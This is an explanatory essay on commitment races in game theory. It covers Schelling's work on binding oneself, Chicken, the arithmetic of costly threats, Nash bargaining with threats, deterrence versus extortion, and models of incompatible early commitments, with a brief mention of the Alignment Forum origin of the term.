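# Costly commitments to harm others in commitment races

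## What a commitment race is

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before the others do, so each commits earlier, and with less knowledge, than would be best for all. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. The idea grew out of bargaining theory, where an agent that has visibly made itself unable to back down can often get more than one that can still give way. An agent can sometimes gain this advantage by committing to harm anyone who refuses its demand or tries to exploit it.

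These commitments are puzzling because an agent that wants only to do well for itself, and has no wish to see anybody suffer, binds itself to an act that would harm both itself and another agent and help nobody. If the commitment works, the other agent gives way and the first never has to carry out the act. Otherwise, it must do something it has no reason to want.

### Commitments, threats and credibility

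A commitment binds the later conduct of the person who makes it, even when keeping it has become burdensome. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) mentions a smoker who goes on holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. By the third evening she may want one badly, but she can't get any. A mere resolution to stop smoking would not have been a commitment in this sense, because nothing would have held her to it.

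A threat is a commitment to harm another agent if it does, or fails to do, some stated thing. A parent who tells her quarrelling children that she will cancel the family holiday unless they stop is making a threat in the strict sense, because she wants the holiday too. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police would want to call them anyway. Schelling suggests the word "warning" for such cases, in which the speaker only tells the other party what the speaker already has reason to do.

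The parent's quiet drive depends on whether the children believe her threat. A threat is credible when the other side believes, with good reason, that the agent will carry it out by doing the threatened harm once the condition is met. The children will take her seriously if they have seen her turn the car round before, but not if they have heard the same words on every trip and always reached the beach.

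The parent's incentives also change over time. Ex ante, before the children have responded, the threat looks good because it will probably quiet them, and she loses nothing if it does. Ex post, after they have gone on fighting, turning round spoils the holiday for everyone in the car and cannot bring back the quiet drive. She made the threat to influence the children, and carrying it out adds nothing to that influence once they have ignored it.

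So the parent needs something to hold her to her word, and Schelling describes several options. An agent can remove its ability to back down, like the driver who goes too fast to stop. It can hand the decision to somebody who has their own reasons to carry out the threat. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the company wants to protect its reputation for later accidents. Or the agent can make backing down so painful that even a mutually damaging act becomes the better choice, for instance by making sure it will look like a coward in public if it yields.

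On this account, it doesn't matter how much the threatened act would hurt the person making the threat, so long as the other side believes the threat. Schelling gives the comic example of a man at breakfast who threatens to blow his brains out onto his neighbour's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If the neighbour knows that the man has arranged to have no choice, the man gets the toast, just as he would have by threatening to throw his scrambled eggs. Schelling takes a grimmer example from a nineteenth-century history of India. The Bhats and Charans, bards revered in the west of the country, carried bullion through districts where a strong escort would not have been enough to protect it. When robbers approached, a bard would announce that he was going to wound himself, and if they came on he did so, in the last resort stabbing himself in the heart or killing his own child.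 Robbers feared having a bard's blood on their heads, and they knew that bards kept their word.

Commitments need not be hostile. Borrowers can get loans because lenders can sue them if they don't repay. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give the example of a driver in busy traffic who will make room for another to cross several lanes only if the other can commit to moving along and not staying in the gap. They also caution that some of the capabilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. A device that makes promises believable may also make threats believable, so making agents worse at committing could also make it harder for them to cooperate.

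### The game of Chicken

The standard illustration of a commitment race is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives example payoffs, with the first driver's listed first. Each driver prefers higher numbers.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
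| **First driver goes straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. If the other driver swerves, going straight yields 5 and swerving yields 3. If the other driver goes straight, swerving yields 1 and going straight yields 0. Each driver therefore has to choose based on what they expect the other to do.

Now suppose that the first driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out the window in full view of the second. She can no longer swerve, and he knows it. He now gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, so he swerves and she gets 5. Having fewer options helps her only because he believes she can't swerve. If he had been looking in his mirror when she threw the wheel out, he might have gone straight, hoping she would yield, and she could not have avoided him.

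The second driver can reason the same way and throw out their own steering wheel. Whoever throws first gets 5 and the other gets 1, so both have a motive to hurry and to act before making sure what the other is doing. If both throw out their wheels, the cars crash and each driver gets 0. Each would now prefer to give way and get 1, but neither car can turn. The drivers have made incompatible commitments, meaning commitments that cannot all be satisfied, because each is bound to a course that works only if the other yields.

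A car without a steering wheel goes straight whatever the other driver does, so the driver's commitment is unconditional. Schelling treats this as a way of moving first. With a threat, the agent instead commits in advance to a response and lets the other side move first. Either commitment leaves the agent worse off than it needed to be if the other side does not yield.

### Schelling's discovery

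In 1993, Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea had come to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years working on foreign-aid and military negotiations in Europe and Washington, where he continually saw the idea at work. He began to write it up after moving to Yale in 1953. This led to a paper on bargaining, then one on limited war in 1957 and his book in 1960.

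Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considers a buyer and a seller who could both gain from any of a range of prices. Each would rather concede than lose the deal, and each knows this of the other, so nothing in the situation determines the price. Schelling argues that one side can settle it by a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

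Schelling's main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer can say that he will not go above $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim has become true, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling himself points out that this commitment is weak, because the seller may offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

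Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, to see what would happen if commitment were easy. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart." Bargaining becomes a contest to make the first firm offer. If the two must bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale.

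That imaginary culture already contains a commitment race. Schelling thought the real world differed because people and nations have no simple, universal way of binding themselves. They can try in many ways, but most are ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available. This would have slowed any race, since an agent gains little by committing quickly if it cannot reliably bind itself.

Nuclear strategists took up the same idea. According to a Hudson Institute collection of his remarks, Herman Kahn wrote in *On Escalation* (1965) about the "rationality of irrationality," his term for bargaining tactics in which a negotiator benefits from behaving irrationally, or just from the other side believing that he will.

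### Kokotajlo's statement of the problem

The name "commitment race" comes from *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Kokotajlo tried to generalise a problem that, by his account, others had been thinking about for a decade. He described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, though in a September 2020 note he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

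The argument concerns consequentialists, by which Kokotajlo means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care about history, including whether their present options result from somebody's malice. Philosophers often use the word more broadly, so "pure consequentialist" is a safer name for this kind of agent. Someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer, whatever the consequences, because they think giving in to blackmail is wrong is not a pure consequentialist.

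*The Commitment Races problem* describes such agents as both "bullies" and "cowards", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, but they also adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, and so give in to credible threats. Both traits follow from the definition. An agent that considers only what its options will now bring about has no reason to pass up a threat that would benefit it, or to resist one when resisting would have worse consequences than giving in.

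When two of these agents interact, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does. Kokotajlo's examples are playing Chicken, dividing a pie, and extracting concessions. In the last example, an agent able to do serious harm succeeds unless its victim has already committed not to give in. The agents would do better as a group if they learned about the world and each other before committing, but each does better individually by committing sooner.

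Kokotajlo grants part of the objection that people seldom behave like this. Even a pure consequentialist will refuse to give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if giving in today would invite more bullying tomorrow. He thinks that this concern for reputation fails when the stakes are high enough or the reputational effects weak enough, and that committing early can sometimes be worthwhile even between agents that meet repeatedly. The definition also implies that the pressure to race depends on how many of the other agents are cowards in Kokotajlo's sense, because a bully gains nothing by threatening an agent that never gives in, and loses something by carrying out the threat. His argument is strongest for a population of pure consequentialists, and it does not show that any actual population is like that.

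In this argument, an agent commits first if the other agent learns of its commitment before making its own choice. Kokotajlo points out that agents learn about each other while they are choosing, and that a pure consequentialist yields only to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Schelling's crossed letters illustrate this. Suppose the buyer signs on Monday, the seller signs on Wednesday, and both letters arrive on Friday. The buyer gained nothing by signing two days earlier, because the seller did not know of his commitment when she made hers. Schelling also noticed that a bargainer who is known to be unreachable by messages may have an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter him from making his own. An agent may therefore want to commit before it has found out much about the others, since what it finds out may oblige it to give way.

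An agent can go further and become updateless, which means it follows the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, even after learning facts that make the act the policy requires look bad. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once.

### Spiteful acts and spite

An agent can harm both itself and another without hating the other, as the game of Chicken shows. Suppose the first driver has thrown away her steering wheel and the second refuses to yield. If she could still swerve, she would get 1 and he would get 5. Instead they crash and each gets 0, so going straight lowers her payoff by 1 and his by 5. This makes it a spiteful act, meaning one that harms both another and the agent who does it, whatever the motive. She bears him no ill will and had expected him to swerve.

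Spite is a desire to frustrate what others want for its own sake, at least under some conditions. In Schelling's story of the house, the buyer's bet gives him the upper hand unless the enraged seller "withholds the house in sheer spite." Such a seller gives up a profitable sale because he would rather see the buyer go without. Imagine another seller who feels no anger but bound himself long ago never to deal with buyers who use such tricks, hoping that they would hear of it and not try. He refuses the same $16,000. The two refusals look the same and cost both sides the same amount, but only the angry seller gets something he wants. The other seller feels no spite and acts spitefully only to keep his commitment, so he would welcome an honourable way out.

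The difference also affects credibility. The angry seller needs no device to hold him to his refusal, because he will still want to refuse when the time comes. An agent without spite has to bind itself or pretend to want revenge, and Schelling remarks that the pretence probably comes most easily to people who really are vengeful. An agent can also use someone else's spite. One of Schelling's examples of commitment is deliberately giving sadists the authority to punish. The threat is credible because the sadists take pleasure in causing pain, even though the person who gave them the authority may not.

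## Why a threat can pay in advance and cost everyone later

An agent that feels no spite may still have a reason to commit to a spiteful act if the other side is likely enough to give in. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how likely that has to be.

### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose agent B has something worth v to both B and agent A. A demands it and commits to doing harm h to B if B refuses. A would lose c by doing the harm. B gives in with probability p. Gains and losses are measured from the outcome without the threat, in which B keeps the thing.

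If A commits, it gains v with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is p·v − (1 − p)·c. This is positive when p is above c/(v + c). The table shows the outcomes when v is 10, c is 5 and h is 40.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no threat** | 0 | 0 |
| **A threatens and B gives in** | +10 | −10 |
| **A threatens, B refuses and A does the harm** | −5 | −40 |

A gains on average by committing if p, the probability that B gives in, is above 5/(10 + 5), or 1/3. A can therefore expect to gain even if B is more likely to refuse than give in. If p is 0.8, A expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7 and B expects −0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = −16. But one time in five B refuses, which leaves A 5 worse off and B 40 worse off than if A had made no threat, and no one else gains the 45 they lose.

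The same fraction appears in a game that the economist Roger Myerson uses to explain property rights in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009). Two players stand near an asset worth V, and each can claim it or defer to the other. If both claim it, they fight and each loses c. A player gains by claiming when the other's chance of deferring is above c/(V + c), so even a small chance is enough when the loss from fighting is small compared with the prize. With Myerson's suggested values of V = 99 and c = 1, the threshold is 1 per cent. If neither player has a recognised right to the asset, there is an equilibrium in which each defers 1 per cent of the time. They then fight about 98 per cent of the time, and each gains nothing on average.

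The harm h does not appear in A's sum at all. It matters to A only because it makes B likelier to yield. If B thinks that A will carry out the threat with probability q, refusing costs B an expected q·h, and B does better to yield when q·h is more than v. With a threatened harm of 40, B should yield if it thinks the chance is above one in four. With a harm of 100, one in ten is enough. Suppose that raising h from 40 to 100 costs A nothing extra and lifts p from 0.8 to 0.85. A's expected gain rises from 7 to 7.75, while B's expected loss grows from 16 to 23.5. A self-interested A therefore has a reason to threaten far more harm than it would ever want to do. (An agent that cares about the harm itself would have to put h into its own sum.)

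Schelling argued in his 1956 essay that no threat is too large to deter, because a threat large enough to succeed never has to be carried out. Threatening atomic destruction for small misdemeanours would be larger than necessary but not too large, unless the threatened person found it too awful to be real and ignored it. There are other reasons to limit a threat's size, since larger harms often take more resources to inflict, and a threat may be carried out by accident or fail for reasons unrelated to its size. An agent that has only a very large threat available can make it smaller by committing to a chance of the harm rather than a certainty.

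Threats also have an advantage over promises for the agent making them. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that the agent has to give something up when a promise succeeds, but not when a threat does. If A offered to buy the thing from B, A would have to hand over something every time B accepted. With a threat, A loses something only when B refuses, so its average loss is 1 at p = 0.8.

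### Why B can ignore a threat without commitment

All of this assumes that A will do the harm if B refuses. Suppose instead that A has only said it will, and can still choose when the time comes. B moves first and either gives in or refuses. If B refuses, A can do the harm and lose 5, or do nothing and lose nothing, so A does nothing. B can work this out beforehand, so it refuses and loses nothing rather than giving in and losing 10. Game theorists call reasoning from the last move to the first "backward induction".

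"A will do the harm if refused, and B gives in" is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing its own plan alone. Given A's plan, B does best to give in. Given that B gives in, A loses nothing by its plan, since it never has to act on it. But if B did refuse, A would do better to drop the plan than to carry it out. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, proposed a stricter test in 1965. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's plan has to be the best one from every point in the game onward, including points that the players do not expect to reach. A's threat fails this test, and in the only subgame perfect equilibrium B refuses and A does nothing.

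According to Myerson, Schelling's book helped bring about this change in the theory. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, had argued that theorists could treat any game as a single simultaneous choice of complete plans. That form hides the order of moves and the question of whether a player would want to carry out a threat. Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people bind themselves to promises and threats, and that the prevailing approach to cooperative games had assumed those questions away.

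People do not fully follow backward induction. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) had 294 participants play games in which one player could share or grab, and the other could respond to a grab by accepting it or destroying everything. In one version, sharing gave the first player $5 and the second $15. An accepted grab reversed these amounts, and punishment left both with nothing. The second player therefore gained $10 if the first shared and gave up $5 to punish, the same v and c as in the model. If players care only about money, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for the first to grab and the second to accept.

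In half of the sessions the second player could send a message first. Over all the games, first players shared 58 per cent of the time when messages were allowed and 41 per cent when they were not, although the messages bound no one and so should have made no difference. In the simpler games, 66 per cent shared after a threat and 46 per cent after some other message. Second players whose threats had failed punished 43 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those who had not threatened. This last difference doesn't prove that making a threat caused people to carry it out, because the second players chose their own messages, and those readier to punish may also have been readier to threaten.

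The cost of punishing still mattered. In the simpler games without messages, second players punished 65 per cent of grabs when punishing cost them $1 and only 8 per cent when it cost $5. First players shared 68 per cent of the time in the $1 version and 8 per cent in the $5 version. So unbacked threats have some force between people, but little when they would be expensive to carry out. Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute the punishing to anger, which can serve the same purpose as a commitment.

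### Making the threat credible

To get the full benefit of its threat, A must change the last step of the backward induction so that, after a refusal, it either has to carry out the threat or prefers to.

An agent can arrange in advance to be unable to back down. Schelling mentions a person who visibly carries explosives that any attack would set off, killing both the attacker and the carrier. This may deter an assault better than explosives that the carrier could decide not to set off. Similarly, a country can station a small force where it could not escape, which makes full resistance more likely if an enemy attacks. Schelling compares such arrangements to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which is about who was last able to prevent an accident. Someone making a commitment aims to leave that chance with the other side and to make sure the other side knows it.

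A can also pay for the harm before B decides. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement. If the defendant refuses to settle, a plaintiff who would have to pay a lawyer 5 to go to trial has good reason to drop the case. If she has already paid the 5 and cannot get it back, going to trial costs her nothing more, so even a slight chance of winning makes it worthwhile. This makes her threat credible, but she has paid c whether or not it works. Ignoring that slight chance of winning, her expected gain is p·v − c, so the threat is worthwhile only if p is above c/v, which is 1/2 rather than 1/3 with the numbers used here.

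Delegating a threat also works if the delegate's salary depends on carrying it out and, as Schelling adds, the delegate bears none of the further costs. An insurance company, for example, sues more readily than a motorist would. Union officials may do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks. If the members have come to expect $2 an hour and think that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less, the officials may lose their posts by accepting $1.60. This makes it harder for the officials to avert a strike, and the management can see that. Like the house buyer's bet, delegation works less well if the other side can bargain with the third party. It also works less well if the person who gave the instructions can easily change them.

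An agent can also stake its reputation. Suppose A expects to make similar demands of other people, and would lose more than 5 from their refusals if it backed down now. Then A does better by carrying out the harm even after B has refused, but only because of the effect on those later demands. Myerson's example is the destruction of Melos, described in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War. The Melians were Dorians, and they hoped Athens would be content with a reputation for subduing islands settled by Ionians. The Athenians believed the other islands would take any leniency as a sign that they could revolt, so they destroyed Melos even though this took an expensive expedition.

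Reputation can also work between just two parties. In another of Myerson's examples, each player can gain 20 by turning aggressive in a first round. In a second round, the players get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, and a player who is friendly to an aggressive partner gets nothing. Each can threaten to be aggressive in the second round if the other is aggressive in the first. The threat is credible because, once both expect hostility, neither can do better by being friendly alone. It is large enough to deter because the 30 a player would lose later outweighs the 20 it could gain now. Carrying it out leaves both worse off than a friendly second round would.

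A reputation can only hold an agent to its threat if other people can tell whether it kept its word, so vague terms let it avoid carrying the threat out. *Credible Commitments* gives a Cold War example in which the Soviet Union stages border clashes, moves in troops to restore calm and then closes the corridor to West Berlin, and at each step can deny that it has invaded anyone. A threat to go to war over an invasion does little to deter this, because no single step seems worth a war. Schelling's remedy is to divide the threat into smaller ones. A donor country that threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds may not be believed, but it can cut a little aid for each small misuse, and the first few cuts make the rest more believable.

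Other ways of committing depend on what the agent is like. For example, an agent may really be vengeful, or a computer program may be able to show others the code it will run.

Even when a commitment is well made, both sides would like to call off the harm once B has refused and A has not yet acted. If B offered 3 to be let go, A would have 3 instead of −5 and B would lose 3 instead of 40. But if B could foresee this deal, it would have no reason to pay 10 at the start. A therefore has to rule out in advance a deal that both sides will want if B refuses, and the more thoroughly it does so, the more certain the harm becomes after a refusal.

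### Nash's bargaining with threats

In the model, A demands a fixed amount. Threats can also determine how much one side has to pay, and John Nash worked out a theory of this before Schelling wrote his essay. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier account of bargaining to include threats. Each player first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if the two fail to agree. They then bargain, knowing both threats. The threats fix what each player would get without an agreement, and Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over those amounts. In a version that RAND published in 1950, Nash derived his solution both from general properties that a solution should have and from a model of the negotiation.

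To apply this to A and B, suppose they can agree on any payment t from B to A. Without an agreement, A gets −5 and B gets −40, so the payment leaves A better off by t + 5 and B by 40 − t. The product of these gains is largest when they are equal, which gives a payment of 17.5. In general, t is (h − c)/2. Each extra unit of harm that A can threaten without hurting itself more raises the payment by half a unit, even though A never carries out the threat. A would also choose a threat that hurt it more, as long as the extra harm to B was greater.

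B can threaten too. If it threatens to do 20 of harm to A at a loss of 10 to itself, a breakdown would leave A with −25 and B with −50, and the payment falls to 12.5. B improves its position by making a breakdown worse for both of them.

Nash assumed that the players would have to carry out their threats. This let him ask which threats they should choose, but it left the problem of credibility unsolved. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce offer a firmer basis for his solution and apply similar reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. They consider enforcing threats much less of a problem in this repeated setting than in Nash's one-off setting.

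### Why anyone ever carries out a threat

Nash's players always reach an agreement, so the harm never happens. It would never happen in the simpler model either if B knew everything that mattered and had made no commitment of its own. B would see that A was bound, compare a loss of 10 with a loss of 40, and give in. The probability p would be 1, and A would gain 10 without losing its 5. On this reasoning, threats would be common but never carried out. Since a bound A does the harm only when B refuses, something else has to explain why B refuses.

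One explanation is that the threatener doesn't know how strongly its target will resist. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, which deals with military threats, compares states to poker players who can see only their own cards. If a state knew its adversary's resolve, it could demand exactly as much as the adversary would concede. Suppose A demands family rings from five people. Four of them value the ring at 10, but the fifth values hers at 50 and would rather suffer a harm of 40 than lose it. If A cannot tell them apart, it can threaten all five, knowing that one will refuse, and still expect to gain 7 per person. A then has to harm one person in five, even though nobody has made a mistake.

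If A knew which ring was worth 50, it could leave that ring's owner alone. Without knowing, it could instead threaten everyone with a harm of 60, and she would give in too. A's lack of information therefore gives it another reason to raise h, which is dangerous if A has misjudged how much she cares.

B may also wrongly disbelieve A's threat, or never receive it. Schelling observes that genuine disbelief or obstinacy can protect a person, but only if the other side notices it before committing. Being out of town doesn't help if the threat is already binding when the messenger arrives.

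Or B may have bound itself not to give in, which is the victim's defence in *The Commitment Races problem*. If A learns of this before binding itself, A's p falls to zero and it has no reason to threaten. If A has already bound itself, neither can back down, and B will refuse even though it now understands the consequences.

### Extortion and deterrence

So far A has used a threat to extort something from B. The same arithmetic applies if A uses a threat to protect something of its own. Suppose B wants to steal a thing worth 10 from A, and A binds itself to do 40 of harm to any thief, even though A would lose 5 by doing so. If B refrains, A is 10 better off than it would have been after the theft. If B steals anyway, A loses a further 5 by punishing it. The threshold is again 1/3. A still has an incentive to threaten more harm than it would want to carry out, and if deterrence fails, punishing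 B may not bring the thing back.

Deterrence and extortion affect B differently, however. A's threat against thieves does no harm to someone who doesn't want to steal. Behaving well doesn't protect a victim of extortion, because the threat is aimed at people who are merely keeping what they have. A deterrent threat can therefore protect innocent people, including people other than A, while an extortionate threat takes from them. This is a good reason to judge the two differently, even though they create the same problem for an agent whose threat has failed.

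Deterrence and extortion both need a promise alongside the threat. Myerson points out that a nation trying to deter attacks has to treat those who refrain better than those who attack. If B expected to be harmed either way, it would have no reason to hold back. The same requirement applies to an extortionist. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but may be unable to, because the prisoner cannot convincingly promise not to inform on him.

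In both cases, the effect on other people can give A a reason to carry out a threat that has failed. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 2022) considers a rule that allows the police to use deadly force after a threat of it has failed. If the police caught more suspects under this rule than under one that let them only threaten, the force might be defended as a way of discouraging similar wrongs by others. It might then be justifiable in the aggregate, even if nobody could justify it against the particular suspect. But an extortionist who carries out a threat against one shopkeeper so that the rest of the street will pay is also using harm to influence others. Whether such harm is justified therefore depends at least partly on whether the threats protect people from wrongs or make it easier to wrong them, and not only on the benefit to later threats.

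The two sides may disagree about whether a threat is deterrence or extortion. A demand to leave a piece of land is deterrence if the land belongs to the one making the demand, and extortion if it doesn't. Similarly, Myerson argues that a nation may react strongly to even a tiny violation of its border, for fear that a weaker response would invite larger ones. If its neighbour draws the border somewhere else, the neighbour will see that reaction as an unprovoked attack and have the same reason to hit back.

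## How early commitments collide

Two nations that disagree about their border should compare maps before either commits to defending a line. But if the nation that commits first is likely to get its way, each has a reason to commit before seeing the other's map. Commitments made this way are more likely to be incompatible, because nobody has checked them against each other.

### The case for hurrying

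An agent that commits early can change what the other side does, provided the other side learns of the commitment in time, but waiting would let the agent find out what the prize is worth, what the other side wants and whether the other side has already bound itself.

Suppose Ruth and Sam have 100 to divide. If both wait until they know more, they will settle on 50 each. If Ruth binds herself today to take 60, Sam will hear of it and accept 40. But because Ruth knows little today, there is a 10 per cent chance that she has overlooked something, such as a promise Sam has already made to somebody else. If she has, both get nothing.

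Ruth expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 from committing today, which is better than 50. Sam's expected payoff drops from 50 to 36, so together they expect 90 instead of 100. If Ruth's early commitment succeeds, her extra 10 comes out of Sam's share, and if it fails, they both lose the same amount. She therefore has a reason to commit sooner than would be best for the two of them, because she counts her own gains and losses but not Sam's.

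She has more reason to commit early if she thinks Sam may hurry too. If she expects Sam to be patient, she needs a chance of success above 50/60, or about 83 per cent, to make committing worthwhile. If she expects him to commit tomorrow, with the same 10 per cent risk of a mistake, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 40 = 36 to her. She would then commit today with any chance of success above 60 per cent, which shows that an agent will commit on less information when it expects others to hurry.

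*The Commitment Races problem* compares commitment races to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot of money grows each time a player leaves it alone. Either player can end the game by taking the larger share. Each wants to do this one turn before the other would, so by backward induction the first player takes the larger share immediately, while the pot is still small. In a commitment race, the agents' knowledge of the world and of each other grows instead of a pot of money.

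### Two demands for 60

Now suppose Ruth and Sam must each decide whether to lock in a demand for 60 before seeing what the other has done. The table gives Ruth's share first.

| | Sam stays free | Sam commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth stays free** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Ruth commits to 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a form of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one player commits and the other doesn't, and neither leads to conflict. But if nothing distinguishes Ruth from Sam, they can't tell which of them should give way. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each commits with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between committing and staying free.

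If Sam commits with probability x, Ruth expects 60(1 − x) from committing and 50(1 − x) + 40x from staying free. These are equal when x is 0.2. Each therefore commits one time in five, and in 4 per cent of meetings both commit and get nothing. On average each gets 48, 2 less than if neither could commit.

If conflict leaves each of them with −100 instead of 0, the probability of committing falls to 1/15 and conflicts fall to about 0.4 per cent of meetings. Each gets about 49.3 on average. Both are better off when conflict is worse, because they commit so much less often that the total expected loss falls from 4 to about 1.3.

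That result depends on Ruth and Sam judging each other's odds of committing correctly. Suppose each believes the other commits only one time in twenty. This is below 1/15, so both think committing is worth the risk, both commit, and each loses 100. Making conflict worse therefore makes collisions rarer if agents understand each other, but if they don't, it makes the collisions more harmful. In a commitment race, agents commit before they have had time to learn how likely the others are to commit.

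The example also takes the demand of 60 as given. An agent in a race may have to commit to an amount without knowing what the other side could accept, and it may demand much more than 60.

### How much to demand

In standard theory, a bargainer in a single meeting should ask for everything. Pei (2025) sets out the reasoning in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, drawing it from a 2008 paper by Ellingsen and Miettinen. Suppose that committing costs a small fee of 1. Ruth should not pay it to lock in 50 or less, because she would never get more than she would by staying uncommitted. The same is true of Sam, so each would only pay to commit to more than 50, and any two such commitments must clash.

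Instead of demanding 60, Ruth does better to demand all 100 with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise stay free. If Sam has committed, any commitment by Ruth gets her nothing, and this gamble at least saves her the fee 40 per cent of the time. If Sam has stayed free, the demand for 60 gets her 60, while the gamble gets her an average of 80 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50), before the fee. The same comparison rules out every demand for less than 100.

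Ruth and Sam are each left with two options, to demand everything or stay free. In two equilibria, one of them takes everything. In the mixed equilibrium, each commits 98 per cent of the time, about 96 per cent of meetings end in conflict, and each gets 1 on average. Conflict was rare when the demand was for 60 because the one who yielded still got 40. Someone who yields to a demand for everything gets nothing, so they have hardly any reason to hold back. Even if each loses 100 in a clash, they still collide in about 11 per cent of meetings.

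### Commitments that may not hold

These calculations assume that a commitment, once made, always holds. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, gave Schelling's idea its first formal treatment and assumed that players cannot be sure of this. In the model, as Dutta (2011) describes it in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each player privately learns whether backing down would lose it nothing or more than the whole prize is worth, and then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. Each player may therefore demand too much, hoping that it will be stuck with its demand while the other can still back down freely.

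Crawford showed that two rational players can fail to agree in this way. When a high cost of backing down is unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

Weak commitments make disagreement unavoidable, and the reason is easiest to see in a version that Dutta studies, where both players learn after a clash how much each would lose by backing down. Suppose Ruth and Sam were both going to ask for 50, and each has a probability q of getting stuck with their demand. Now suppose Ruth asks for nearly everything instead. If she is free to back down, she can still accept the 50 that Sam's demand leaves her. If she is stuck and Sam is free, he gives way and she gains nearly 50. If both are stuck, she loses 50. The gain has a probability of q(1 − q) and the loss a probability of q², so the larger demand is worthwhile whenever q is below one half. Sam can make the same calculation,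 and if both act on it when q is 0.3, they deadlock 9 per cent of the time.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, as Dutta describes it, each commitment holds with a fixed probability, no matter how much the player demands. Both players then try to commit to taking the whole prize. If each attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of meetings end in conflict.

Dutta argues that the size of a demand does affect whether it succeeds. If Ruth demands more, Sam loses more by giving in, so he will sometimes stand firm where he would have yielded to a smaller demand. In Dutta's model, the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the value of the prize, and players observe the costs with slight errors before deciding whether to back down. Under these conditions, demanding everything is never an equilibrium. The players never end in disagreement if they face the same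 uncertain cost, and they also avoid it when their costs are independent, as long as high costs are likely enough.

Dutta's real-world example is an Indian campaign for an anti-corruption law, led by the activist Anna Hazare. Hazare and the government made incompatible public demands before either could know whom the public would support. Hazare drew enormous crowds and would have lost his credibility with them by retreating. The government had less to lose and backed down. As Dutta's model requires, both sides knew from news reports and rallies who had more to lose before either had to decide whether to back down. Agents that bind themselves irrevocably before they meet cannot back down later, so the models in which commitments always hold describe them better.

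The number of parties matters too. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers groups whose members can declare in advance that they will vote against any proposal giving them less than some minimum. If a proposal needs everyone's consent, as any deal between two agents does, there is always an equilibrium in which the group wastes part of what it has to divide. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can do without a member who asks for too much.

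### Pretending to be stubborn

An agent that cannot bind itself may still profit if others think it might be unable to compromise. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that each bargainer has some chance of being an obstinate type that always demands a fixed share and rejects anything less. Ordinary bargainers then imitate the obstinate ones. Once two of them make incompatible demands, each waits for the other to give in, and the first to compromise reveals that it is ordinary.

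Suppose Ruth and Sam have both demanded 60, and each values a payoff 5 per cent less for every year it is delayed. Sam could have 40 now by giving in, so he loses about 2 for each year he waits. If Ruth gives in, he gets 20 more. He is therefore willing to wait only if she has at least about a 10 per cent chance of giving in each year, and the same is true for her. In equilibrium each gives in at that rate, and the quarrel lasts about five years on average if both are ordinary.

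Abreu and Gul show that the delay disappears as obstinate types become extremely rare. In that case, if both sides can also choose from a wide range of demands, their shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates, so the more patient side gets more. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, put obstinate types into a laboratory version of the game and found that participants did imitate them.

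An ordinary bargainer in this model can give in at any moment, so the two sides in a clash lose time but not the whole prize. An agent that has really committed itself can no longer give in. The two kinds of agent look alike, so an agent facing a committed opponent may hold out for years, believing that the opponent is bluffing.

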